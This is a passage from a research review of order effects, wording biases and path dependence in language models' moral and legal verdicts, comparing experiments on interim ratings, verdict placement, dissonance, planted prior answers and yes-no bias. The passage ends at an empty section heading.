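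People who leaned toward guilty also gave final estimates about 24 percentage points higher than people who saw the same evidence but leaned the other way. This doesn't prove that stating a leaning commits people to it, since those who found the first half of the evidence more convincing would give higher final estimates anyway.

The interim question may have created little commitment in any of these experiments. Engel and colleagues told participants that their leaning was not binding, and a rating of 7 halfway through a case doesn't contradict a rating of 4 at the end. The results are evidence against the idea that any interim judgment helps the side presented first, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of a public or final decision.

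### Why order mattered with a single rating

The four models giving moral advice showed no significant order effect when one message contained both considerations, but GPT-4o showed a clear order effect even when it gave a single rating after reading everything. This goes against the first prediction, unless GPT-4o forms a leaning partway through the prompt.

The most obvious difference is that GPT-4o had to answer with only a number, while the models giving moral advice wrote free-form replies in which they could discuss both considerations before recommending anything. Bessis and colleagues avoided chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning first, because that reasoning might contain interim judgments. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the interim rating, but it leaves open whether written reasoning would have removed the order effect. An experimenter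 could test this by running the single-rating version with and without a written analysis before the number.

The version of GPT-4o tested is also old, dating from May 2024. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an order effect roughly a quarter as large. Age can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than GPT-5.2 and showed no significant order effect within one message. Two models from one company are too few to tell what changed between them.

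The legal summaries are longer than the one-line considerations in the dollar-store case, so the first part of the evidence is further from the question. Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the evidence also changes its position in the prompt, and suggest adding filler text to separate the effects of order and position.

The content of the evidence may also affect the result. In another of the Polish cases, a witness says he bought cannabis from Jakub P. and later retracts this, explaining that he had been afraid of punishment. In the reversed version, the retraction comes first and the accusation last. Details such as "questioned again" still show which statement was made later, but a model that treats the last statement it reads as the most recent would overlook them. Bessis and colleagues similarly suggest that models may give more weight to later statements because these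 often serve as updates or conclusions in ordinary language. If so, the order effect could be weaker when a model weighs a reason to buy something against a reason not to, because neither reason updates the other.

Order doesn't always affect people's legal judgments, either. *Combined anchoring* describes a preregistered experiment in which 475 German law students read the demands of the prosecution and the defense. Both demands influenced their decisions, but the order of the demands made no difference.

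### Three prompts meant to reduce the bias

Following OpenAI's advice for writing prompts, Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the case. One told the model to act as a legal expert and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. Another told it to take its time and reason carefully. The last also told it to be prepared to justify its rating with specific elements of the case.

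Under the baseline prompt, the recency effect averaged about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2 across trials with and without an interim rating. The table shows how much each prompt changed this effect.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (p = .075) | +0.03 (p = .62) |
| Careful reasoning | −0.32 (p = .003) | +0.07 (p = .28) |
| Justification | −0.16 (p = .12) | +0.39 (p < .001) |

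Only one prompt significantly reduced the order effect, cutting it by about a fifth for GPT-4o but not reducing it for GPT-5.2. The justification prompt roughly doubled GPT-5.2's effect. Both models still showed a significant order effect under every prompt.

The prompts did no better with the interim rating. None of them significantly changed GPT-4o's rise in guilt ratings. In GPT-5.2, the legal-expert and justification prompts increased the gap between final ratings with and without an interim rating, by 0.16 and 0.23 points respectively. Under the careful-reasoning prompt, GPT-5.2's averages looked more like the human pattern, in which the interim rating moves the final one toward whichever side came last. However, this difference between prompts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

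These results are a reason not to rely on general appeals to be careful or impartial, but they are weaker evidence about prompting as a whole. A model that may write only a number can't carry out the careful reasoning or give the justification in its visible answer. The prompts, as Bessis and colleagues describe them, also didn't mention order or ask the model to compare the two parts directly. Asking the model to list the evidence on each side before rating guilt would be a more demanding test of prompting.

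### Order effects between moral dilemmas

Expertise and reflection don't reliably protect people from order effects in moral judgment. Most research on these effects reverses the order of whole dilemmas rather than the order of considerations within one. In two well-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. According to the review in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), people tend to approve of switching the trolley if they judge that dilemma first, but disapprove if they have just judged the pushing dilemma.

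Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the dilemmas also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they made participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario, but this did not reduce the order effects. The careful-reasoning prompt likewise did not reduce GPT-5.2's order effects.

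In five studies reported in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, 1,023 people judged pairs of life-or-death legal cases, such as whether a hospital may let a patient end his life on its premises so that he can donate his organs. Order changed the judgment of one case in each pair and left the other stable. The second judgment sometimes moved further from the first, although a common explanation, that people want to appear consistent with their previous answer, predicts that it will move closer. The asymmetry fits better with another explanation, that the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook in the second. But when the experimenters highlighted that information directly, they could not reproduce the effect.

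## When a model's own earlier verdict comes first

When a model answers "don't buy" in the dollar-store case and then explains itself, its verdict is already in the input as it writes the explanation. An explanation that supports the verdict is unsurprising, since the user asked for one. It is still unclear whether giving a verdict changes the model's later judgments. The fourth prediction was that a verdict given midway would protect the side it favors, and the sixth was that judges would re-rate the considerations to fit the verdict.

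A model might agree with an earlier verdict out of commitment, meaning that it defends the verdict because the verdict was its own. It might also be imitating the text already in its input, whoever wrote it. When the earlier verdict came from other people or models, agreement might be conformity, meaning that the model goes along with them because of who they are or how many there are. Experimenters can separate these explanations by keeping the text the same and changing its author. Commitment predicts a larger effect when the model is the author, while imitation predicts the same effect for every author.

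### Verdict before or after the explanation

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each decided who was at fault (the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one) or asked for more information.

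In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. The explanation-first format reversed this order with almost the same wording. The system-message format kept the verdict first but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. The table shows how many verdicts on 100 unedited posts differed from those in the standard format. The last column gives the share of all 2,939 posts on which three identical runs did not all reach the same verdict.

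| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Three identical runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |
| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

The first column shows the effect of the verdict's position alone. The second combines two changes, because the system-message prompt moved the instructions and also shortened the definitions of the verdicts. On average, the system-message prompt flipped as many verdicts as putting the explanation first, even though it kept the verdict first. GPT-4.1 is much of the reason the averages match. Without it, they would be 23% for explanation first and 17% for the system message.

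The paper's abstract reports 67.6% agreement between the structured formats, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In an appendix, average agreement between pairs of formats is higher, ranging from 71% to 78% across the four models. The table implies about 77% agreement on unedited posts when only the position of the verdict changes.

Repeat disagreement can't be subtracted directly from these flip rates. The last column compares three runs, and when one run differs from the other two, only two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the comparable figures for two runs are about 3% to 9%. The 100 posts were also not typical. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose 25 for each of four verdicts by GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them. These verdicts were among the least stable in the study, so repeat disagreement was probably higher on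 the 100 posts than on the full set. The flip rates for DeepSeek and Qwen are still too high for repeat disagreement to be a likely explanation, but it might account for most of Claude's 13 flips in 100 posts.

The formats also differed in how often models blamed exactly one side. They did so in 71.0% of verdicts in the standard format, 67.2% when they explained first, and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system message. Writing about the conflict before deciding may make a model more inclined to see fault on both sides or neither, but this shift is only about half as large as the one from moving and rewording the instructions, which didn't involve deliberation.

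None of this is evidence that models commit to their earlier verdicts, because in the standard format the model gives only one verdict. The difference between the formats arises from path dependence through text in the input, since a model that explains first has its own explanation in its input when it gives a verdict. An explanation written by someone else could have the same effect, which an experimenter could check by giving one model another model's explanation and asking for a verdict.

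### Whether thinking first helps

If verdicts changed because the standard format made the models decide too early, the changes should largely disappear in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer in either format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with two fairly well-controlled comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version, in 61.3%. These figures include the system-message format, so they might partly hide a benefit specific to the position of the verdict. But they give little reason to think that a lack of deliberation was the main problem.

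The models may also take a side early in their thinking. Using a judge model, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated that in 58% of reasoning traces, the model took a side in the first third of the analysis, before adequately considering both parties. The rate was 51% for Claude and 68% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. This resembles the leaning described in the third prediction, which should sustain itself and favor whatever came first. However, a model would also be right to take a side early if the case were easy. To show that the early leaning affects the verdict, researchers would have to replace it with the opposite leaning and let the model continue.

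### Instability in close cases

The same study offers some support for the fifth prediction, that order effects should be larger in close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts 15 times each to find the ones on which a model's answers varied most. Verdicts on these posts also flipped more often after edits to the text, such as retelling the story in the third person. The correlations across the models range from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract, but from 0.23 to 0.49 in the main text.

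Even the higher figures are weak evidence for the prediction, because the flips came from edits to the story, not from a change in order. Close cases would also flip more often without any edits. A model that gives one verdict 70% of the time and another 30% of the time will disagree with itself in 42% of pairs of runs on the same post (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To support the prediction, the flip rate in close cases would have to rise by more than this repeat disagreement does. Huang and Zhang provide better evidence, because they compared pushback with a control and found that it had a larger effect on vignettes with divided answers.

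### Reasons given before and after a decision

If a verdict changes how a model weighs the considerations, the reasons it gives after deciding should differ from those it gives before. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared these reasons. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the decision, and others asked for the decision first.

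A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist, meaning they appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. The other half were deontological, meaning they appealed to duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The table gives averages across all models. The score for saving the larger group runs from 0 (the model always saves the single person) to 1 (it always saves the group).

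| | Reasons before decision | Reasons after decision |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, but on average it leaned very slightly toward consequentialism. It leaned toward deontology in the dilemmas about gender and social status. The difference between the formats is clearer, since in all four kinds of dilemma models gave more consequentialist reasons after deciding than before.

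Surprisingly, the models appealed more to outcomes in the format where they saved fewer people. As one explanation, Samway and colleagues propose that models deciding first rely on associations from training, such as a preference for doctors over criminals, and then construct a justification. A model that has chosen to save one doctor instead of five criminals can't justify the choice by the number of lives saved, but it can cite the doctor's future contribution, which is also an outcome.

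This would be rationalization, which is close to what the sixth prediction describes, but the averages don't establish it because the two formats produced different decisions as well as different reasons. A model that saves the doctor for the sake of future patients, and says so, is not rationalizing. The cleanest comparison would use only cases where a model made the same decision in both formats. A stronger test would insert the opposite decision as the model's own and check whether the model then gave reasons for that decision and rated them as stronger than before. The experiments on coherence shifts in people had participants rate the same claims before and after a verdict, but neither of the experiments on verdict order did this with a model.

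Another result does not clearly support rationalization. Samway and colleagues correlated how often each model used a type of reason with how often it saved the larger group. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons given before the decision, and the researchers infer that explanations given afterward are less faithful to how the model decided. But if models adjusted their reasons to fit a verdict, reasons given afterward should match it at least as well as reasons given before. The broad categories may hide such a match, since "future contribution" can justify saving either group. The correlations also compare whole models, so they don't show how any one model arrived at a particular decision.

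Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that had to reason before deciding. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in all six pairs, but gave more consequentialist reasons in only five. Reasoning before a decision therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on the kind of reasons a model gives.

### A dissonance experiment on GPT-4o

The most direct test of dissonance in a language model copies the essay-writing experiments on people. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it the next task was unrelated, asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

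In a first study with 150 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings were about one standard deviation above the control group's after a favorable essay and about one below after an unfavorable one. Lehr and colleagues note that this could be a "context window effect", in which positive or negative text leads to more of the same. They reasoned that such an effect should not depend on whether the model believed it had chosen the essay.

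Their second study therefore varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice, with 150 conversations in each of six conditions. In the choice conditions, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the no-choice conditions, they told it which essay to write. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favorable to Putin.

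| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The rating gap between the favorable and unfavorable essays was 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it, so about three-quarters of the larger gap was already there when GPT-4o had no choice. Choice raised ratings by 0.39 for the favorable essay and lowered them by 0.17 for the unfavorable one, but it also raised the control ratings a little. Relative to the control groups, choice added 0.29 in the favorable direction and 0.27 in the unfavorable direction, and both differences were significant.

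One possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when offered a choice, and those essays then influenced it more. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for the ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, although four measures can't capture every difference between the two sets of essays.

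The prompts also differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The choice prompt was a polite request that mentioned a need for essays on both sides, while the no-choice prompt was an order. A model might respond to the tone, or to the hint that the researchers were even-handed, without representing anything as its own choice. Comparing a polite order with a blunt one, with no choice offered in either, would show how much of the effect tone can produce.

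Lehr and colleagues interpret the result as "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but stress that it is probably a form of mimicry and has no bearing on consciousness. GPT-4o fits the textbook account of dissonance, in which choice matters, better than the people in the multilab replication did. One possible reason is that its training data contained that account, though no experiment discussed here tests this.

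### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested the part of the explanation that depends on who wrote the essay. They repeated the first of the two studies three times, with either GPT-4o writing the essay or the user supplying it. One version used the chat interface, another used the developer interface, and the third put the whole exchange in a single message, with labels showing whether the model or the user had written each part. The ratings shifted toward the essay in every condition.

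This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have written anything, which supports the imitation explanation, but it doesn't show whether authorship makes the shift larger. A person might also think better of a politician after reading a favorable essay, and better still after writing one, so we need to compare the sizes of the two effects. Cummins and colleagues also didn't repeat the manipulation of choice, which Lehr and colleagues had relied on to rule out a simple effect of context.

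Cummins and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that "it was the context" can't be a rival to any other explanation, because everything a language model writes depends on the text in its context window, including the offer of a choice. This is right, but it doesn't settle the dispute in their favor. It is more useful to ask which features of the context matter, because a model that responded to its own authorship and apparent freedom would behave differently from one that responded only to how positive the text was.

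In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), the original team rejects the charge of anthropomorphism and presents new data that it says invalidate the opposing evidence. The most informative experiment would combine the two designs. GPT-4o would receive the same offer of a choice or the same order, followed by either its own essay or one of equal length and strength from another conversation. If choice increased the shift only for GPT-4o's own essay, this would be evidence of something like commitment. If choice increased the shift for both essays, the wording of the prompt would be a more likely cause.

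Language models don't always change their stated attitudes in experiments of this kind. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated participants that combine a language model with decision rules from dissonance theory or one of two rival theories. A simpler version, called the "Minimal actor", showed no attitude change in any condition. This does not contradict the Putin results, because the simulations played human participants, while GPT-4o answered as itself.

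### The words "your previous answer"

Cummins and colleagues changed who had written an essay. Wang and Koch changed only the label on a bare answer, attributing it to the model, the user or another AI. They used 78 dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale and always planted one of the six answers the model had not favored. They counted the model as adopting the planted answer if it then gave that answer a higher probability than its original favorite.

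| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Imitation alone can't explain these differences, because the planted answer was the same. The word "your" mattered most. In a smaller test with 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 81% of planted answers when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13% when the prompt kept "Note that" and dropped "your". It adopted 24% when the prompt kept "your" but dropped "Note that", so the high rate required both, although "your" was enough for Qwen-3.7-Max.

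The models had never given the planted answers, so they were responding to a claim about their past rather than to a commitment they had made. Such a claim can be useful information, since an adviser who learns that they previously reached a different conclusion has some reason to reconsider. GPT-4o may also have read the sentence as an instruction to repeat the answer. Whichever explanation is right, a false statement about an earlier verdict was enough to change the next one, which is a problem for anyone who lets users edit a conversation's history.

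The effect was much weaker in the other five models, most of which were newer. GPT-5.4 adopted only 12% of the answers described as its own, and its rate for another AI's answers was 5 points lower. Of these five models, Qwen-3.7-Max had the widest gap, at 27 points. GPT-4o was unusually sensitive to statements about its own past, so its response to an apparent choice in the dissonance experiment may not carry over to current models.

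Wang and Koch then tested whether the planted answers would survive an argument for the model's original favorite. Between 26% and 47% of the adopted answers survived in seven of the eight models, and 86% survived in Qwen-2.5. Wang and Koch call this path dependence. But the test was a separate, single prompt that restated the planted answer before giving the counterargument, so there was no intermediate judgment for the outcome to depend on.

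Answers attributed to the model itself did not survive more often, as they should have if the label made the model more committed. For GPT-4o, survival was close to 24% whether the planted answer was attributed to the model, the user or another AI. This counts against the fourth prediction, though not decisively. GPT-4o adopted far fewer answers from another AI, and these were probably the ones it was already most inclined to accept, which would make them more likely to survive. Comparing survival on the same dilemmas and planted answers would remove this difference.

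In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, the prompt reminded the model of its real earlier answer, the one it was most likely to give, and then argued for a different one. When the two answers were at most two points apart, models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward the new one. When they were at least four points apart, models moved only 7% to 24% of the way. An earlier verdict therefore doesn't fix the next one, and small revisions are easier to get than reversals. But every argument came with the reminder, so the results don't show whether the earlier answer held the models back or whether they would have resisted a distant position anyway. The interim guilt ratings, which increased recency, were a better test of commitment in this respect because they were compared with a condition that had no interim rating.

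### Verdicts from other models

A model in a group reads other models' verdicts as well as its own. Wang and Koch had a model judge a dilemma, read arguments from three peers and judge again. The peers were copies of the same model instructed to argue for assigned positions, and zero to three of them supported the first verdict. The table shows the average change in the probability of that verdict for four of the seven models tested.

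| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two least capable models, gave way steadily as more peers opposed their first verdict. The other five became more confident in theirs even when two of the three peers opposed it, and some gave way only when all three disagreed. With unanimous opposition, the probability of the first verdict ended below one-half in 92% of trials for the two weaker models and 42% for the five stronger ones. Wang and Koch conclude that more capable models are more independent. GPT-5.4 is an exception, since unanimous opposition lowered the probability of its first verdict by 0.38, slightly more than it did for Phi-4.

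Each additional opponent also brought another argument, so the steady decline in the weaker models, which looks like conformity, could instead be a response to the arguments. Showing the peers' votes without their arguments, or attributing all three arguments to one peer, would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of how many peers held a view.

The rise under two-to-one opposition is the closest thing in these experiments to a model defending its own verdict. It is hard to explain as conformity or as imitation of the peers' arguments, because both should have favored the majority, which was on the other side. But a model that answers the same question twice may become more confident because its first answer is in the input, and the lone supporter may have made a particularly good case. The experiments lack a comparison with a model that reads the same three arguments without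 having given a verdict first. If that model favored the majority while the model with an earlier verdict did not, that would be good evidence for the fourth prediction.

Wang and Koch varied how many peers took each side and how far their positions were from the first verdict, but not who spoke first. When models speak in turn, the first speaker's verdict becomes part of the input for every later speaker, which could give the first speaker more influence. The recency effect across messages suggests that the last speaker might have more influence instead. An experimenter could test this by collecting each model's verdict in private, then rotating the same models through every speaking position and comparing their final verdicts with the private ones.

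## Answer order and wording mistaken for moral preference

Many tests of a model's values ask for a one-word verdict on a dilemma. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models have a "yes-no bias" on such questions. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of buying from the dollar store and when asked whether it opposes doing so. Asking each question hundreds of times did not average out the bias, and people who read the same dilemmas did not show it.

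A bias toward answering "no" could be mistaken for a moral preference, such as caution about drastic acts. When a question ends "answer yes or no", a model may answer "no" because it rejects the act, because it has an answer-position bias toward the last option, or because it has learned to produce the word "no" more often.

### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tried to separate these possibilities using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The dilemmas included sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying.

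Huang first measured each model's stance without using "yes" or "no". The model separately rated how acceptable an action and its alternative were. The questions varied in wording, scale range, and whether high numbers meant acceptable or unacceptable. The stance is the average rating of the action minus that of the alternative, and runs from −1 to +1.

The models then answered yes-or-no questions in four versions, which asked whether they approved or opposed and printed either "yes" or "no" first. A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so across the two questions its share of "yes" answers minus its share of "no" answers is zero, whatever its view. Any other result is a bias, which Huang divides into two parts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model answers both questions in the same way:

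- With "yes" printed first, it says "yes" 35% of the time and "no" 65%, a difference of −30 points.
- With "no" printed first, it says "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 55%, a difference of −10 points.

Averaging the results from the two orders cancels the effect of position, so the average of −20 points measures the bias toward the word "no". Half the gap between the two results, −10 points, measures the bias toward the last option. The two biases add up to −30 points when "no" comes last and partly cancel, leaving −10, when it comes first.

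This still doesn't separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for rejecting what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and let each letter stand for "yes" in half the prompts. If a model still leans toward rejecting the proposal, the word "no" can't be the reason.

### Results for each model family

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models and concluded that the pull toward a verdict was close to zero in all of them. An expanded version covered 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with about 1.35 million responses, and found exceptions. The table gives its results in percentage points for 18 of the dilemmas. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no" or toward the last option. The Claude and GPT models had reasoning turned off, while the Gemini models had it set to high.

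| Model | Total bias, "yes" printed first | Part due to position | Part due to the word | Pull toward the "yes" verdict with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −91 | −21 | −70 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −33 | −40 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −32 | −9 | −23 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −27 | −13 | −15 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +7 | −4 | +11 | +26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1 | −2 | +3 | +10 |
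| GPT-5.4 mini | +1 | +1 | +1 | +22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −8 | −5 | −3 | +42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +3 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −2 | +3 | −6 | −2 |

A large bias toward "no" appears only in Claude models, and not in all of them. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. (This excludes the 19% of its responses that gave no usable answer.) The four Claude models that favored "no" showed almost no bias toward rejecting when the options were labeled A and B instead, so their bias came from the word "no" and its position.

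The standard question largely hid a bias in Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's verdicts looked balanced when the answer options were "yes" and "no", but when they were A and B, it picked whichever letter meant "yes" 71% of the time. Perhaps a tendency to agree and a tendency to choose the word "no" had canceled out in the yes/no version. Even a tendency to agree is not a moral preference, because a model that says it both approves of and opposes the same act has not expressed a view about it.

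The size of these pulls also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang mostly changed one verb, from "approve" to "oppose", whereas Cheung and colleagues rewrote the whole question. When Huang retested three models with rewritten questions, Luna's pull toward the "yes" verdict fell from 42 points to 13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a 29-point pull toward "no" appeared. The biases of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 grew. Luna's 42-point pull was therefore specific to one type of question rather than a general tendency to agree.

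The models' stances were much steadier. Across equivalent rating questions, they typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1. They also matched what models chose when answering in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. Both results suggest that most of these models had a fairly consistent view and that the yes-or-no question distorted it.

Disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt can't explain the distortion. In the July version, most models gave the same answer every time to 82% to 92% of the prompts. Yet for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, at least two logically equivalent wordings produced opposite majority verdicts. Testing only one wording many times would have made these models look reliable.

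Huang tested newer models than Cheung and colleagues did, so the results don't show what caused the original bias. In the closest comparison, Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 with Cheung and colleagues' question wording. The bias was 12 points toward "no" when "yes" came first, and about zero (+1) after averaging over both orders. The 95% interval for that average ran from −12 to +16, so a moderate bias toward either word is still possible.

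In Cheung and colleagues' data, rewording moved people's choices by about 12 points on average, without favoring "no". That shift is smaller than the bias in four of the Claude models but larger than that in the GPT and Gemini models, so not all language models are more sensitive to wording than people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* also leaves open whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

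### What extended reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the total bias in most of the Claude models where it was large. It fell from 91 points to 22 in Sonnet 4.5, from 74 to 42 in Haiku 4.5 and from 32 to 4 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, the bias toward the last option nearly disappeared, but the bias toward "no" did not. Reasoning increased the bias in GPT-5.4 mini, from almost none without reasoning to 19 points toward "yes" at low effort and 11 at high effort.

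A reasoning setting does not guarantee how much a model will reason, and models often reasoned very little. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its responses. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. Comparing settings can therefore miss the effect of reasoning unless the experimenter checks how much the model reasoned.

### A formula for shifted verdicts

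Huang describes the effect of a framing, meaning one way of putting the question, with a formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model endorses the action, and θ is the model's stance. One framing adds the shift *m* to the stance, and the mirrored framing subtracts it. The number *s* sets how sharply the verdict depends on the stance, and a smaller *s* means a more decisive model. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a probability.

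Suppose a model somewhat favors an action (θ = 0.5), *s* is 1, and the shift is deliberately large (*m* = 1). One framing then gives σ(1.5), or 82%, and the other gives σ(−0.5), or 38%. Averaging the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), cancels the shift. The log-odds here are 1.5 and −0.5, so their average is 0.5, which equals θ/s. The table repeats the calculation for a more decisive model with the same stance and shift.

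| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing that adds *m* | 82% | 99.8% |
| Framing that subtracts *m* | 38% | 12% |
| Gap between framings | 44 points | 88 points |
| Average log-odds (θ/s) | 0.5, or 62% | 2, or 88% |
| Average of the percentages | 60% | 56% |

The more decisive model looks half as stable, although the framing shifts both models' stances by the same amount. Averaging the percentages across framings also makes it look less committed to the action (56% against 60%), even though it would endorse the action more often without the shift (88% against 62%). This happens because the shift is larger than the stance, so one framing reverses the model's preference. If the stance were larger than the shift, a decisive enough model would give nearly the same answer under both framings.

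Averaging log-odds recovers θ/s rather than θ, so it can't separate a strong stance from a decisive model. It also assumes that the two framings push equally hard in opposite directions. It fails when all the answers to a prompt agree, as they usually would in twenty runs at a true rate of 99.8%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. Huang avoids these problems by measuring the stance separately with ratings.

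For Haiku 4.5, Huang's estimates for the pull toward the word "no" are *m* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.38 without reasoning, and *m* = 0.17 and *s* = 0.14 with it. Reasoning reduced the shift (*m*) by more than half, but it also made the model more decisive (lower *s*). For a dilemma with a stance of 0.7, the formula gives a gap between framings of about 27 points without reasoning and 2 points with it. For an exact tie, the gap is about 50 points without reasoning and 54 with it. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a test made up only of close dilemmas would show no improvement.

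The number *s* is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. In two open-weight models, where Huang could read the probabilities directly, reasoning roughly halved *s* while the sampling temperature stayed the same.

Huang also tested the formula on ten new dilemmas, fixing its predictions before decoding Haiku's yes-or-no answers. The formula predicted pulls of 44 points toward "no" and 37 toward the last option, and the observed pulls were 49 and 32. It did much worse on individual dilemmas, with correlations of only 0.20 for the pull toward "no" and 0.39 for the pull toward the last option. Reusing the average position effect from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate than the formula. The formula usefully summarizes how framing shifts can distort verdicts, but there is little evidence yet that it can predict the distortion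 in a particular case.

### When "no" also means doing nothing

Cheung and colleagues also reported that language models show a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers can't reflect a consistent view about euthanasia.

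Across eight models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Random answering would produce two "yes" answers about as often as two "no" answers, but Gemma gave two "yes" answers in only 1% of pairs, so randomness is a poor explanation for its result. Because "no" means doing nothing in both versions, this rate alone doesn't show whether a model prefers inaction or the word "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two "yes" answers in 23% of pairs, which could equally reflect a preference for acting or for the word "yes". Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

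Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced how often they gave two "no" answers. This doesn't show which preference is responsible, because reasoning also weakened the bias toward the word "no" in several of Huang's models. The rate also depended on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept those on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, and the rate on these averaged about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all valid scenarios.

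### Which prompt changes moved the trolley answers

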